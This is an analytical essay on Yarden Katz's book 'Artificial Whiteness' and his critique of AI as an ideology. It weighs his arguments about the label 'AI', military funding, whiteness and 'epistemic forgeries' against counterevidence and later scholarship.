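# Yarden Katz's "Artificial Whiteness" and the critique of AI as an ideology

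## Yarden Katz and his early writing on AI

Yarden Katz is a former AI researcher who became one of the field's more radical critics. In his main work on the subject, *Artificial Whiteness* (2020), he argues that "artificial intelligence" (AI) is a label that academics, companies and armies keep redefining to serve empire and capital, and that it has never named a stable technology or science. He sees whiteness similarly, as a changeable ideology that upholds white supremacy rather than a skin colour. Katz wants people to withdraw from AI, whereas many other writers want to make it safer or fairer.

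Katz developed his critique of AI in stages. In 2012, in a long interview with the linguist Noam Chomsky, he asked whether AI was good science. By 2017 he was asking whose interests the term "AI" served. *Artificial Whiteness* grew out of the second question, though it still gives considerable attention to the first.

### Career

Katz worked in academic AI in the early 2000s, and the items at the bottom of his *Publications* list are about logic-based AI. One describes a program that draws inferences from facts written in OWL, a logical language for describing things on the web. Another uses default logic, in which a program may conclude that a bird flies and then retract that conclusion when given the fact that the bird is a penguin. Katz therefore had firsthand experience of this kind of work while statistical methods were displacing it.

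Katz trained in cognitive science at MIT, took his doctorate there, and moved into biology, where he worked on the statistical analysis of RNA sequencing data. When he posted *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), he listed affiliations with Harvard Medical School's systems biology department and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. In *Artificial Whiteness*, he later named the Berkman Klein Center as a place that reoriented itself towards AI after a multimillion-dollar grant.

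Katz now teaches at the University of Michigan, where he is an assistant professor of American culture and digital studies, according to *L'Shleimut*, a Kirkus Reviews notice of his 2026 book on Jewish radicals and medicine. He writes less about AI than he used to. His Monthly Review essay *Intelligence Under Racial Capitalism* (2022) traces the ranking of people by "intelligence" from eugenics to the present-day education system. His University of Michigan faculty page, *yarden katz*, also lists a May 2025 article with Justin Podur, "The Genocide in Palestine Is Powered by Zionism, Not 'AI'", which puts "AI" in quotation marks, as he has long done.

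### Rules, networks and rewards

In symbolic AI, programmers write knowledge as symbols and rules, and the program reasons by applying the rules. The expert systems of the 1970s worked this way. DENDRAL, usually counted as the first, identified chemical structures from mass spectrometry, a technique that breaks a substance into charged fragments and measures them. Chemists gave its developers rules about which structures produce which readings. The program searched through the possible structures, using rules of thumb to keep the search short.

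Programmers train a neural network instead of writing such rules for it. The network consists of simple units joined by numerical weights. Programmers give it an input, such as a photograph, compare its output with the right answer, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the weights capture a statistical relationship between inputs and outputs. Researchers in the 1980s called this approach connectionism. "Deep learning" is the current name for training networks with many layers on large amounts of data.

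Reinforcement learning does not use right answers either. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, combined this with deep learning in a system that played Atari video games. The system took screen images as input and used the game score as the reward.

The word "reinforcement" comes from behaviourism, the school of psychology that B. F. Skinner championed. Skinner explained behaviour by the rewards and punishments that had followed it, and saw little value in theories about hidden mental mechanisms. Chomsky made part of his reputation by attacking Skinner's account of language. He argued that the mind must already have a rich internal structure, because people produce and understand sentences they have never encountered, and children learn to do this from patchy exposure to language.

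### The Chomsky interview

Katz interviewed Chomsky at MIT on April 9, 2012, and The Atlantic published the interview that November as *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (2012). A symposium the year before had prompted the interview, because Chomsky had complained there that AI was reviving behaviourism with better computers.

Much of the conversation draws on the work of David Marr, an MIT neuroscientist who held that one can understand a system like vision at three levels. The computational level describes the task, which for vision is to identify the objects in an image that falls on the retina. The algorithmic level gives a procedure for doing this, and the implementation level describes how cells carry it out. Marr wanted scientists to define the task first, since otherwise they might record from thousands of neurons without knowing what to look for. Chomsky liked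 the approach for systems that process input, but said it fits poorly with a body of knowledge such as arithmetic, which can be used by many procedures but is not one itself.

Chomsky's best-known example concerns physics. Suppose someone closes the physics department, films endless hours of whatever is happening outside the window, and has the biggest computer available analyse the tapes statistically. Chomsky grants that the machine would predict the next scene better than the physicists ever could, but he denies that anyone would have learned any physics. Physicists since Galileo have instead looked for principles by studying idealised cases, such as frictionless planes, and added the real-world complications later. Chomsky therefore distinguishes a standard of success that is met by approximating a mass of unanalysed data from one that is met only by explaining why the data look as they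 do. He thought AI had drifted towards the first standard because it led to useful products.

Katz also offered his own ideas in the interview. He suggested that probability theory could connect noisy data to the rich internal structures Chomsky believed in, which would remove most of the conflict. Chomsky answered that there was nothing wrong with statistics and asked what one was using it for.

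Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, had already replied to the symposium remarks in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, arguing that Chomsky had generalised from one weak kind of model. A Markov chain predicts each word from the few words before it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and a memory of two, it needs a quadrillion probabilities. It still can't determine whether the verb in "I never, ever, ever fiddle around" should be "fiddle" or "fiddles" once the number of "evers" exceeds its memory. Norvig conceded these limits, but noted that other probabilistic models work over grammatical trees and do not have this defect.

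Norvig also addressed Chomsky's famous strings, "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words backwards. Chomsky had used them to argue that statistics cannot detect grammar, because nobody had ever encountered either string. Norvig cited a simple statistical model that scored the grammatical string as 200,000 times more probable. He then built a cruder model, trained it on books printed before 1955, and found the grammatical string about 10,000 times more probable.

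These results refute several claims about what statistical models cannot do, but they do less to show that such models explain anything. Norvig answered that description and insight have always advanced together, and that the ideal gas law is both statistical and illuminating. Yet one of his own examples supports Chomsky's view. If every Supreme Court justice shakes hands with every other, a formula and a ten-row table give the same number of handshakes for any court of up to nine. Norvig said the two express the same theory. He also admitted that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a justice, and that advantage is close to what Chomsky means by understanding.

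Not all linguists sided with Chomsky. *Straw men and Bee Science*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, mostly supported Norvig. As of 2026, Norvig has won the engineering half of the dispute. The chatbots and coding assistants in daily use are trained neural networks, and they routinely write grammatical sentences. The scientific half is still open, because we can't infer from a model's fluency whether people acquire language in anything like the same way.

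### The 2017 essay

Norvig had written, a little sheepishly, that work derived from Claude Shannon's probabilistic theory of communication earned several trillion dollars a year, while work derived from Chomsky's theories earned well under a billion. He offered this as one more sign that the statistical approach worked. Five years after the interview, Katz, by contrast, cited profits as a reason why companies would promote a narrow idea of intelligence. He quoted Microsoft researchers who valued a 0.1% gain in predicting clicks on advertisements at hundreds of millions of dollars.

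Katz criticised the usual history of AI, in which researchers overpromised in the 1960s, the field collapsed by the late 1980s, and it came back when computers got fast enough. He objected that the term "AI" had changed its meaning, from mostly logic and symbols in the 1970s to statistical analysis of huge centralised stores of data by the 2010s. Silicon Valley had been selling that analysis for years as "big data". He called the change a rebranding and blamed large technology companies for much of it.

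Katz counted mentions of "artificial intelligence" and "big data" from 1980 to 2016 in Factiva, a database of news and other publications. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" rose briefly in the mid-1980s, began climbing again in the late 2000s and rose fastest in 2013, after "big data" had caught on. Separate counts for The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal showed a similar revival. He also found that the share of papers containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" at NIPS, the main machine learning conference, roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015. He then listed eleven academics whom Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Uber and Twitter had recruited to run AI labs, with the number of NIPS papers each had written. Geoffrey Hinton had 58, Zoubin Ghahramani 50 and Craig Boutilier 5. Katz called this paper count a crude indicator of shared interests.

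The numbers show that the label spread and that companies hired from one research community, but they don't show why. In 2012 a neural network from Hinton's group won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within four years DeepMind had built a program that played Atari games and another that beat champions at Go. Newspapers would have written more about AI in those years even if the companies had done no marketing. The hiring table has the same weakness, because a firm that wanted the best neural-network researchers for purely technical reasons would also have recruited at NIPS. The conference figures fit Katz's argument poorly in one respect, since academics there were already using the phrase more often in the 2000s, before most of the corporate labs on his list existed.

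Katz did not deny that technology mattered. He borrowed a point from Seymour Papert, an MIT researcher who had watched an earlier revival of neural networks in the 1980s. Papert accepted that faster computers had played some part, but thought a sociological explanation was needed as well. That modest claim seems right to me about any boom, and "Artificial Whiteness" has better evidence for it than the essay did. Katz reports there that the Global Big Data Conference, founded in 2013, renamed itself the Global Artificial Intelligence Conference within a few years. In 2018 Google renamed its whole research division from Google Research to Google AI while making clear that the usual work would go on, which is what rebranding ought to look like. But these name changes do not show that neural networks are themselves a renamed product, and they do not explain the progress the networks have made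 since.

Companies have also benefited from the vagueness of the label "AI". Katz found a 1985 patent titled "Artificial intelligence system" on a system for accepting a statement, understanding it and responding. He compared it with a 2017 patent that was about as vague. In the book he calls this quality "nebulosity", meaning that AI is useful to powerful institutions because it has no stable definition.

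### Snowden and "governance by the numbers"

In 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed how the US National Security Agency collected data on a global scale with technology companies' cooperation. Katz was already arguing in 2017 that talk of superhuman machines drew attention away from this surveillance, and he made the argument a main theme of the book's second chapter. He argued that "big data" now reminded people of surveillance, while "AI" suggested thinking machines and the future. His example is a January 2014 New York Times report on Google's purchase of DeepMind. The report discussed Google's dominance of search and a founder's warning about superintelligence, but did not connect either with surveillance.

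One article is weak evidence for a claim about public attention. The timing is also unclear, because mentions of AI were already rising before Snowden, and yearly totals don't show whether the 2013 jump came before or after his disclosures. Katz also says it later became common sense that platform companies exploit their users' data. If so, the diversion did not work very well. He does call it temporary, and he may mean only that the new word was convenient for the companies, which is easier to believe than that it changed what the public noticed.

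Katz says more about what the companies wanted the word for. He took the phrase "governance by the numbers" from the legal scholar Alain Supiot. It means defining a metric, imposing it on some area of life, and using rankings to steer the people in it. Learning systems suit this kind of governance because they need a quantity to maximise. A program meant to guide scientists needs a numerical measure of good science, and Google collects citation counts through Google Scholar. Katz admits that the effort to price and rank research is much older than the AI boom, so AI can at most have accelerated it.

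Katz makes a similar case about economic policy. Jerry Kaplan, who wrote a book on work in the age of AI, expected machines to destroy jobs and proposed lowering corporate taxes and restructuring Social Security. Katz saw these as familiar free-market policies, with AI as the new excuse for them. This reading of Kaplan is reasonable, but the few authors Katz discusses do not represent everyone who has written on AI and jobs.

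Chomsky's complaint included none of this, and it would apply to a statistical model no matter who built it. The essay also brings in race, gender and class, and Katz argues that worries about biased sentencing software can distract from the prisons behind it. The essay keeps the criticism of behaviourism from 2012. Chomsky had said that a behaviourist method explains little about minds, and Katz added that it suits people who would like to manage others. He saw an echo of Skinner's plan for a "technology of behavior" in the remark by Google's Eric Schmidt that technology could build "our dream society".

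The charge is only partly fair. Katz notes that some reinforcement learning programs form internal representations that Skinner might have rejected, and that DeepMind's Go program had the rules of the game built in. We can't infer what training produces inside a network just from the fact that engineers used rewards to train it, and an engineer can train a program on rewards without believing that people work that way.

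## The claim that AI is a technology of whiteness

Race was one theme among several in Katz's 2017 essay. In *Artificial Whiteness*, he made it central and used it to explain why the label "AI" keeps changing.

### What Katz means by whiteness

Katz illustrates the elasticity of whiteness with the story of his grandfather, Roger Azoulay, who left Algeria for Palestine in the 1940s. Azoulay thought of himself as French and told the authorities that he came from "Oran, France". The Jewish community he joined saw him as a dark-skinned North African and called him the Hebrew and Yiddish equivalents of "negro". When he wanted to marry a blonde, green-eyed woman, her family made him get proof from the French authorities that he was single. He never became white, but Katz thinks that his marriage, his light-skinned daughters, his respected shop and his open racism towards Moroccan, Yemeni and Ethiopian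 Jews brought him closer to whiteness. His wife's position was also insecure, because she was a Sephardic Jew of Bulgarian origin and the country's elite were European Ashkenazi Jews.

American law has been just as flexible. In 1790 Congress limited naturalisation to "free white" persons. Courts later rejected Japanese applicants because they were not "Caucasian", and rejected Indian applicants because they were not "white", although anthropologists classed Indians as Caucasian. Under English law children took their father's status, but colonial Virginia enslaved the children of enslaved women whoever the father was, which enlarged the slaveholders' labour force.

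Katz takes his theory from three American scholars. Cedric Robinson held that racial orders are unstable and survive by revising a "makeshift patchwork" of science, law and stories, which need not be consistent to be useful. The legal scholar Cheryl Harris argued that American law treats whiteness as a kind of property. As late as the 1950s, courts held that calling a white person black was defamation, but calling a black person white was not. George Lipsitz wrote of a "possessive investment" in whiteness, meaning that people hold on to it because it benefits them. He added that whiteness usually goes unnamed because white people treat it as the norm from which others differ.

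### The argument

Katz makes two claims, and a reader could accept one without the other. He claims that AI serves white supremacy by advancing imperial and capitalist projects, such as wars, surveillance and prisons. He also claims that it does so by copying the form of whiteness, which he calls hollow and shifting. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "AI" has never had a stable definition, and the techniques that go by the name have changed several times.
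2. Through these changes, researchers have kept fitting their work to the aims of armies and companies.
3. Those aims uphold white supremacy.
4. Whiteness has no stable definition either, and people have redrawn it to suit empire and capital.
5. AI is therefore a tool of whiteness that also has whiteness's form.

The naturalisation cases and slave codes are good evidence that whiteness has changed in this way. The claims about AI need more checking.

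Katz's thesis differs from the familiar complaint that AI systems are biased. If a face-recognition program often misidentifies black women, its makers can reduce the error with better data, but on Katz's account even an unbiased program could be a technology of whiteness. In the DigiLabour interview *AI, whiteness, and capitalism*, he repeated his 2017 objection that talk of bias distracts from the prisons.

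Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal make a different argument in "The Whiteness of AI" (2020). They examine how people picture intelligent machines, from the white plastic robots in stock photographs to the white actors who play androids in films. Katz's claims about the Pentagon do not depend on these portrayals.

### A name without a definition

The American logician John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for a meeting he co-organised at Dartmouth College in 1956. According to Katz, McCarthy had considered "cybernetics", the existing name for the study of feedback in machines and living things, but using it would have meant accepting Norbert Wiener as the field's guru. McCarthy had also seen a dull title attract conventional cyberneticists to *Automata Studies*, a collection he edited with Claude Shannon, who had thought "intelligence" too loaded a word for the book. In its citation for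 McCarthy's 1971 Turing Award, the Association for Computing Machinery called it ironic that his most widely recognised contribution was a brand name.

The new name attracted money. Heinz von Foerster, who worked on cybernetics at the University of Illinois, remembered officials telling him they could not fund him unless he was interested in intelligence. Stafford Beer, another cyberneticist, called AI "a con trick" for getting Pentagon money to do what cyberneticists were already doing. Von Foerster's memory is specific and supports Katz's view that the word itself helped attract funding, though both men had lost out to AI and so are not neutral.

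The definition didn't settle later either. An influential 1963 anthology left out neural networks, which had become AI's showpiece by the early 1990s. A survey of practitioners in the early 1980s produced 143 definitions of AI. Katz doesn't say how many people replied or how much their answers differed, so the number may be weaker evidence than it sounds. The anthropologists Alfred Kroeber and Clyde Kluckhohn collected 164 definitions of "culture" in 1952, but few people conclude that anthropology has no subject.

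Katz also moves rather freely between two different claims, that the label "AI" is vague and that it is hollow. Looking back in AI Magazine fifty years after Dartmouth, James Moor admitted that the participants had not agreed on a method, set of problems or general theory, but said they shared a vision of computers performing intelligent tasks. That vision is vague, but it is enough to explain why people with incompatible methods thought they belonged to one field. The sociologist Lucy Suchman also distrusts the label, but she can still say what it covers. Aradau and Bunz (2022), in *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, a survey of left-wing critiques of AI, cite her description of AI as "a cover term" for ways of processing and analysing data that adjust themselves through feedback.

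The word "hollow" also describes AI much less well now than when Katz used it. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry who cannot write code, describes in Boston Review (2024) how ChatGPT coded a language-learning app for him in less than an afternoon. The app works whether or not "AI" is a good label for the technology.

### Military money and the dissenters

Katz has stronger evidence that AI has served the American military. He used a freedom of information request to obtain the 1963 to 2017 AI grant records of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Until the early 1970s, nearly all the grants went to MIT and Stanford. Between 1970 and 1980, those two universities and the Stanford Research Institute received over 70% of the agency's AI money. DARPA's spending held up through the "AI winter" of the late 1980s, when investors were losing patience.

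These shares show how few institutions DARPA funded, but not how much AI depended on DARPA. Figures from 1984 give a better indication of that dependence. The Defense Department funded 62% of MIT's AI laboratories that year and 71% of its computer science department, so AI was, if anything, slightly less dependent on the military than the rest of computing there.

Katz's most detailed case concerns Japan. In the early 1980s its trade ministry announced a "Fifth Generation" project, which included special computers for running expert systems. Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped build DENDRAL and had a stake in the American expert-systems industry, responded with *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a book he wrote with Pamela McCorduck. In a letter about selling it to publishers, McCorduck suggested offering "a hellish vision" of Japanese success and "a celestial vision" of what America could achieve.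 On the cover, the Statue of Liberty has a geisha's face and a robotic arm. Feigenbaum told Congress that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing", which echoed a nineteenth-century slogan for American expansion across the continent. This campaign helped increase DARPA's AI budget. By 1992 Japan was giving the project's software away, and Feigenbaum said no one was using the technology.

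This episode supports Katz's argument better than any other in the book, because an expert with something to sell used a racial image and an inflated threat, and funding followed. It is a weaker example of nebulosity because, as Katz notes, "AI" at the time largely meant expert systems.

The Gulf War of 1990–91 is a better test of how broadly the label "AI" is applied. The US military used a planning tool called DART to schedule the movement of people and supplies from Europe to Saudi Arabia. Pentagon sources said that DART had more than repaid thirty years of DARPA's spending on AI. DART had little in common with the neural networks then in the news. The roboticist Hans Moravec went further, crediting AI with e-mail and the mathematics of packing a transport plane. Katz concludes that anything useful in war can count as AI. Moravec's remark about e-mail supports that conclusion, but DART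 doesn't, because automated planning had been a branch of AI research since the 1960s.

Some of the sharpest criticism of this work came from inside the field. Terry Winograd at Stanford and Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT both refused military funding. In a 1985 article, Weizenbaum discussed DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which was to produce a battle management system, an autonomous vehicle and a pilot's assistant. He said these projects together covered almost every branch of AI. Many of his colleagues thought this breadth left them free to study what they liked. Weizenbaum answered that a student who wanted to do something else would not find a supervisor, because the whole laboratory was already working on the military's projects.

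McCarthy had attacked Weizenbaum before, in a 1976 review of one of his books. Weizenbaum suspected that the Pentagon was funding speech recognition to listen to telephone calls. McCarthy called this "biased, baseless, false" and apparently malicious, and complained that scientists were harming the country by not defending the Defense Department. Snowden's disclosures have since made McCarthy's confidence look misplaced, though they don't show why DARPA paid for speech research in the 1970s.

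Weizenbaum's account is also awkward for Katz, because the vagueness it describes is the Pentagon's. The same is true of a road map that AI researchers drew up for DARPA in the mid-1970s to justify their funding. Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field, noted that the agency's "command-and-control" category was "sufficiently vague" to include much of AI. The researchers had fairly definite projects, such as vision, speech and robotics, and DARPA's categories were broad enough to cover them.

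Military money also shaped much of postwar science, and Katz's own history shows that AI was not special in serving the military. He says that cybernetics catered to war, and that American psychologists tested more than 1.7 million soldiers during the First World War. His best reply is that he doesn't need to show AI was unique, only that military work shaped its ideas as well as its budgets. He can cite Philip Agre, who tried to reform AI from within MIT. Agre developed a rival account of how people act in everyday situations, then watched his colleagues and the Pentagon absorb it into research on "autonomous agents" at a time when the military wanted battlefield robots. Yet Agre also wrote that if AI was the military's servant it had "a wildly indulgent master", a line that Morozov quotes in Boston Review. Both observations can be true, because the military could rarely interfere with researchers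 and still choose which ideas to fund.

### Why call it whiteness?

Even if AI is a vague label that has served the American military, whiteness may be the wrong comparison. "National security" and "development" are also vague, and governments find them useful. Katz finds the same talk of frontiers and colonies in writing about cyberspace and about "artificial life", the attempt to create lifelike processes in software. A label also cannot copy anything. People may keep a word vague simply because that suits them, which would explain much of the history Katz describes without any mention of race.

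Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) offer an explanation of this kind in *Creating certainty where there is none*. They treat AI as a "political concept" in the historian Reinhart Koselleck's sense, a word that people use to rally others towards a future. Nobody can yet check such a word against experience, so speakers with opposing aims can all use it. In 31 texts, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release, they found that both AI's enthusiasts and those who fear catastrophe treat a particular future as nearly certain.

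The sample is far too recent to explain DARPA's early grants, but the idea fits them well, because the officials who told von Foerster that they were funding "intelligence" were funding something that did not exist.

Katz's best answer is that his argument rests on more than a resemblance. He accepts that financial and legal instruments also reinforce white supremacy. He thinks AI stands out because its promoters make sweeping claims about what human beings are, as eugenicists did, and because they keep returning to racial images. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, for example, writes that Athenian citizens had leisure for democracy and art because slaves did much of the work, and asks why AI-powered robots should not replace the slaves. Katz is appalled that anyone could so cheerfully use slavery as a model for a future economy.

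Such images, which vagueness alone does not explain, are evidence that people promoting AI have often drawn on racist and colonial ideas. This conclusion is narrower than Katz's and much easier to defend. The comparison with eugenics depends on his account of AI's "epistemic forgeries", the fictions about knowledge and thought that he believes give AI its authority.

It is harder to show that the military's aims were racial. For AI's first three decades, the Pentagon's main enemy was the Soviet Union. The simulated battlefield that DARPA asked AI researchers to review in 1989 was full of Soviet regiments. Katz could reply that white supremacy, as Harris defines it, is a system in which white people control most power and resources, and that such a system can have white enemies. He also points to American drone strikes in Iraq, Afghanistan and Yemen. The reply is coherent, but it makes the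 premise so broad that almost anything that strengthens the American state would serve whiteness.

Katz's use of "white fragility" is less convincing. He applies Robin DiAngelo's term for white people's anger and defensiveness when someone challenges their racial position to AI researchers who resented criticism. His examples include their reaction to James Lighthill, a mathematician who wrote a damning report on the field for a British research council in 1973, and their hostility to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared AI to alchemy. Katz concedes that neither man attacked AI as a technology of whiteness. Most scientists would be angry if an outsider dismissed their work and put their funding at risk. And if anger counts as support for the thesis, researchers who object angrily to the thesis will seem to confirm it.

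### Japan and China

Katz treats the Fifth Generation project mainly as something Americans used to alarm their own government, but it was also a Japanese state programme with its own aims. In 2017 China's government announced a plan to bring AI into military and civilian affairs, and Aradau and Bunz list the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tencent and Baidu among the leading holders of AI patents. If AI is a technology of whiteness, Katz needs to explain why the Japanese and Chinese governments have wanted it so much.

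The American reaction to China fits Katz's account well. Aradau and Bunz note that a US national commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, mentioned China 604 times in a report of just over 700 pages. Katz compares the alarm of the 1980s with a 2018 issue of MIT Technology Review on China. In both cases, writers warned that an Asian rival might build a new kind of chip, use it to achieve AI and end American dominance.

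Katz's best resource on the foreign programmes themselves is the anthropologist Jemima Pierre's work on Ghana. Pierre argues that white supremacy still shapes countries where few white people live. Katz applies this to Google's AI laboratory in Accra, and notes that Google had promoted its African plans with the question "Why is Africa dark?", a reference to the scarcity of its phones there. The argument works for an American company in a former British colony, but much less well for China, which has its own technology companies and is competing with the United States for power.

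Katz could instead say that any empire can use AI. He does describe a struggle among empires, and he takes his account of whiteness from writers on the United States. This is the more plausible answer, but it changes the thesis, because empire would then explain why the label appeals to so many governments, while whiteness would explain the form it took in America.

### Reviews and later scholarship

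Two academic reviewers welcomed the book. Gregory Laynor of Thomas Jefferson University thought it a much-needed challenge to the mystique of the AI label, though he granted that it "might seem outlandish" to explain AI through Toni Morrison, Herman Melville and W. E. B. Du Bois. Jasmine Clark of Temple University Libraries praised Katz's clear use of terms like "white supremacy" and "imperialism". Clark, who writes as a Black woman in digital scholarship, recognised many of the same problems among scholars there, and observed that the shortcomings Katz describes "extend well beyond AI". She did not mean this as a criticism, but it raises the question of what makes AI special.

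Critical reviews of the book are scarce. The objections above about military funding, other vague labels and the Asian programmes do not come from published reviews, and the replies are the best that can be drawn from Katz's own writing. The nearest thing to a published objection is Morozov's argument in Boston Review against "refuseniks", his name for critics who regard AI as irredeemably colonial or racist. He says they treat AI as one fixed thing, just as its defenders do, and so make little effort to imagine what else computing could have become.

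Katz escapes part of this charge, because he denies that AI is a coherent thing and gives a chapter to alternative sciences of the mind. But he also wants people to refuse AI as a whole, which is hard to do without treating AI as one thing.

The book's influence on scholarship from 2025 and 2026 is also hard to find. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues ask, much as Katz does, how a malleable label comes to serve particular interests. They cite Aradau and Bunz, and better-known critics such as Kate Crawford and Ruha Benjamin, but not Katz. One missing citation proves little, and Katz was not writing only for academics. He told Sirvent (2020), in a *BAR Book Forum* interview, that he hoped the book would give activists and organisers arguments and historical context for struggles they were already in.

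## Three "epistemic forgeries" and the existential-risk debate

Katz argues that AI, like eugenics, draws its authority from "epistemic forgeries". He adapted the term from Cedric Robinson, who wrote about the images of black people that film-makers, playwrights and racial scientists forged to suit those in power. One of Katz's examples is a 1971 claim by Francis Crick, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of DNA. Crick declared that genes explained more than half the difference in average IQ between white and black Americans, and that no foreseeable change in the environment would eliminate it. Anyone who believed this would think reform largely pointless. Katz thinks claims about superhuman machines also make political choices look like facts of nature.

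He describes three forgeries in AI:

1. AI systems capture a universal intelligence that owes nothing to social context.
2. Machines have matched or surpassed human thought.
3. Computation reaches truth on its own, once experts have set up the right conditions.

The comparison with racial science is loose, since ranking machines above people differs from ranking some people above others. It fits best for the claim to universality, where Katz thinks he has found an actual ranking of people.

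### A universal intelligence

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s. The program compared the current state of a puzzle with the goal, chose a step that would reduce the difference, and repeated. They thought people solved problems in much the same way, and tested this on people working through puzzles. Katz relies on the scholar Alison Adam, who inferred that the subjects were a few technically educated students at an American university, overwhelmingly male and probably white and middle-class. The tasks were also narrow. Newell and Simon's circle prized logic and chess, and they treated skill at these as problem solving in general.

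In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Newell and Simon acknowledged some limits, describing their subject as "intelligent adults in our own culture" and leaving out perception, movement, personality and any activity that lasts for days or years. The book also has a chart of human variation. Its "phylogenetic scale" places "Man" above the other primates. A box for cultures lists "U.S.", "French" and "Chinese" from top to bottom, and another for individuals lists "Student", "Worker" and "Hippie". Katz reads all of these as rankings.

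The phylogenetic scale is certainly a ranking, but the others may not be. Something has to come first in any list, and American authors might well start a list of cultures with their own. The chart is better evidence for another of Katz's points, that Newell and Simon treated culture as a variable they could add later without changing the theory.

AI researchers gave up on the program's generality fairly soon. In 1976 Drew McDermott called it "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles", and Peter Norvig admitted in a 1992 textbook that "We Lied about the G". Adam answers, and Katz agrees, that researchers blamed the clumsy program, not the narrow experiments behind it. That is a fair answer, but it makes the forgery a set of habits that persisted after researchers dropped the claim of generality, and it is harder to show that those habits persisted than that the claim was made.

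### Katz's test of Google's captioner

Katz also looked for false universality in a newer system. Google's Show and Tell is a neural network that writes captions for photographs, and its developers trained it on hundreds of thousands of captioned images. Google demonstrated it on bland, generic scenes. Katz gave it photographs whose meaning depends on history, and it produced these captions:

| Photograph | Caption |
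|---|---|
| A Palestinian man at a checkpoint lifts his shirt to show an Israeli soldier that he is unarmed | "A group of people standing on top of a snow covered slope" |
| US marshals escort six-year-old Ruby Bridges to a desegregated school in 1960 | "A group of men standing next to each other" |
| Black South Africans line up to receive apartheid passbooks from white officials in 1960 | "A black and white photograph of a group of people" |
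| An Israeli soldier holds down a Palestinian boy while the boy's family try to remove the soldier | "People sitting on top of a bench together" |
| Palestinians pray in protest outside a mosque in Jerusalem | "A crowd of people standing around a parking lot filled with kites" |

Some of these failures are simply visual errors. The network mistook pale dirt for snow and, Katz guesses, colourful shirts for kites. The passbook caption is accurate but misses the photograph's historical meaning, and only that kind of failure is about history. Katz acknowledges that he hand-picked the images, and he discusses only seven, so the test can't show how often the system failed. It also lacks a human comparison, and a person who had never heard of apartheid could not have explained the passbook photograph either.

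Katz expected the reply that more data would solve the problem. He predicted that further training on labelled images would not prepare a network for the Ruby Bridges photograph, because the picture does not belong to a visual type that the network could learn from other pictures. He may be right about labelled images. But developers now train vision-language models on large amounts of text as well, and most people who understand that photograph also learned its meaning from reading or being told.

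Recent research suggests that such models have learned some history, though not reliably. *A Matter of Time* (2025) describes a method for extracting a timeline from a model's internal representations and using it to estimate an image's date. *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and found limits in their historical reasoning despite their skill at general visual tasks. Neither paper settles Katz's prediction, because OpenAI has since released stronger models and because dating a photograph is much easier than explaining why a man at a checkpoint would lift his shirt.

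Katz's question about whose description counts would remain even with better models. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, wrote many of the training captions. Google also paid workers there to judge the system's captions. They agreed on whether a caption was valid only 65% of the time, and Google averaged their scores. Katz observes that a viewer in Ramallah may see a checkpoint differently from a viewer in London, and averaging hides that kind of disagreement.

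### Machines that surpass human thought

In the 2010s, people who thought AI was overtaking human beings often pointed to games. Katz answers with work by the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues on DeepMind's Atari system. The system had the equivalent of about 38 days of play, yet a person with two hours of practice could beat it at games that required longer-term planning. It was also brittle, and engineers would have to retrain it if someone changed the colours on the screen or wanted it to lose as fast as possible, whereas a person would adjust.

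DeepMind advertised its Go program as "completely tabula rasa", or a blank slate, even though the rules were built in. Katz saw little reason to expect the program to cope with a board of another size. This is a good objection to the advertising, but it hardly affects the claim that the program plays better than people, who also have to be told the rules. In 2019, the year before Katz's book appeared, DeepMind announced MuZero, which mastered Go without being given the rules.

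The Atari comparison shows that people and machines learn differently, but not how capable a machine can become after enough training. Katz was too confident about this when he wrote that the promise of human-level intelligence "always proves too grand". In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

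A reader on Katz's side could reply that mathematics resembles a board game, because its rules are fixed and a computer can check the result. Paid work is messier, and the Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

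AI still falls short of professionals on most of these projects, so the claim that it has surpassed human thought across the board is wrong. But it has surpassed people at some of the hardest intellectual work there is, and it is no longer reasonable to call that narrower claim a "forgery". Katz also argues that talk of surpassing human thought presupposes a single universal intelligence on which to rank people and machines, but it doesn't have to. A machine can prove a theorem that every mathematician who tried had failed to prove, whether or not "intelligence" names one thing.

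### Truth without people

Katz illustrates the idea of self-sufficient computation with a scene from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. The American president does not want to decide who will shelter from a nuclear war in mineshafts. Dr. Strangelove tells him that a computer could do it using factors such as youth, health and fertility, though whoever chose those factors would already have made most of the decision. He adds that top government and military men must of course be included.

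Katz finds the same manoeuvre in the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that each person has only fragments of knowledge, much of it impossible to put into words, and that the market combines these fragments better than any planner could. He also held that capitalists cannot rig the economy as a whole, because nobody has the facts they would need. On this view, the market controls the rich as much as the poor, and nobody is to blame for the outcome. Skinner defended behaviourism similarly. When critics feared that its experts would become a manipulative elite, he answered that these experts "operate upon the environment, not upon people".

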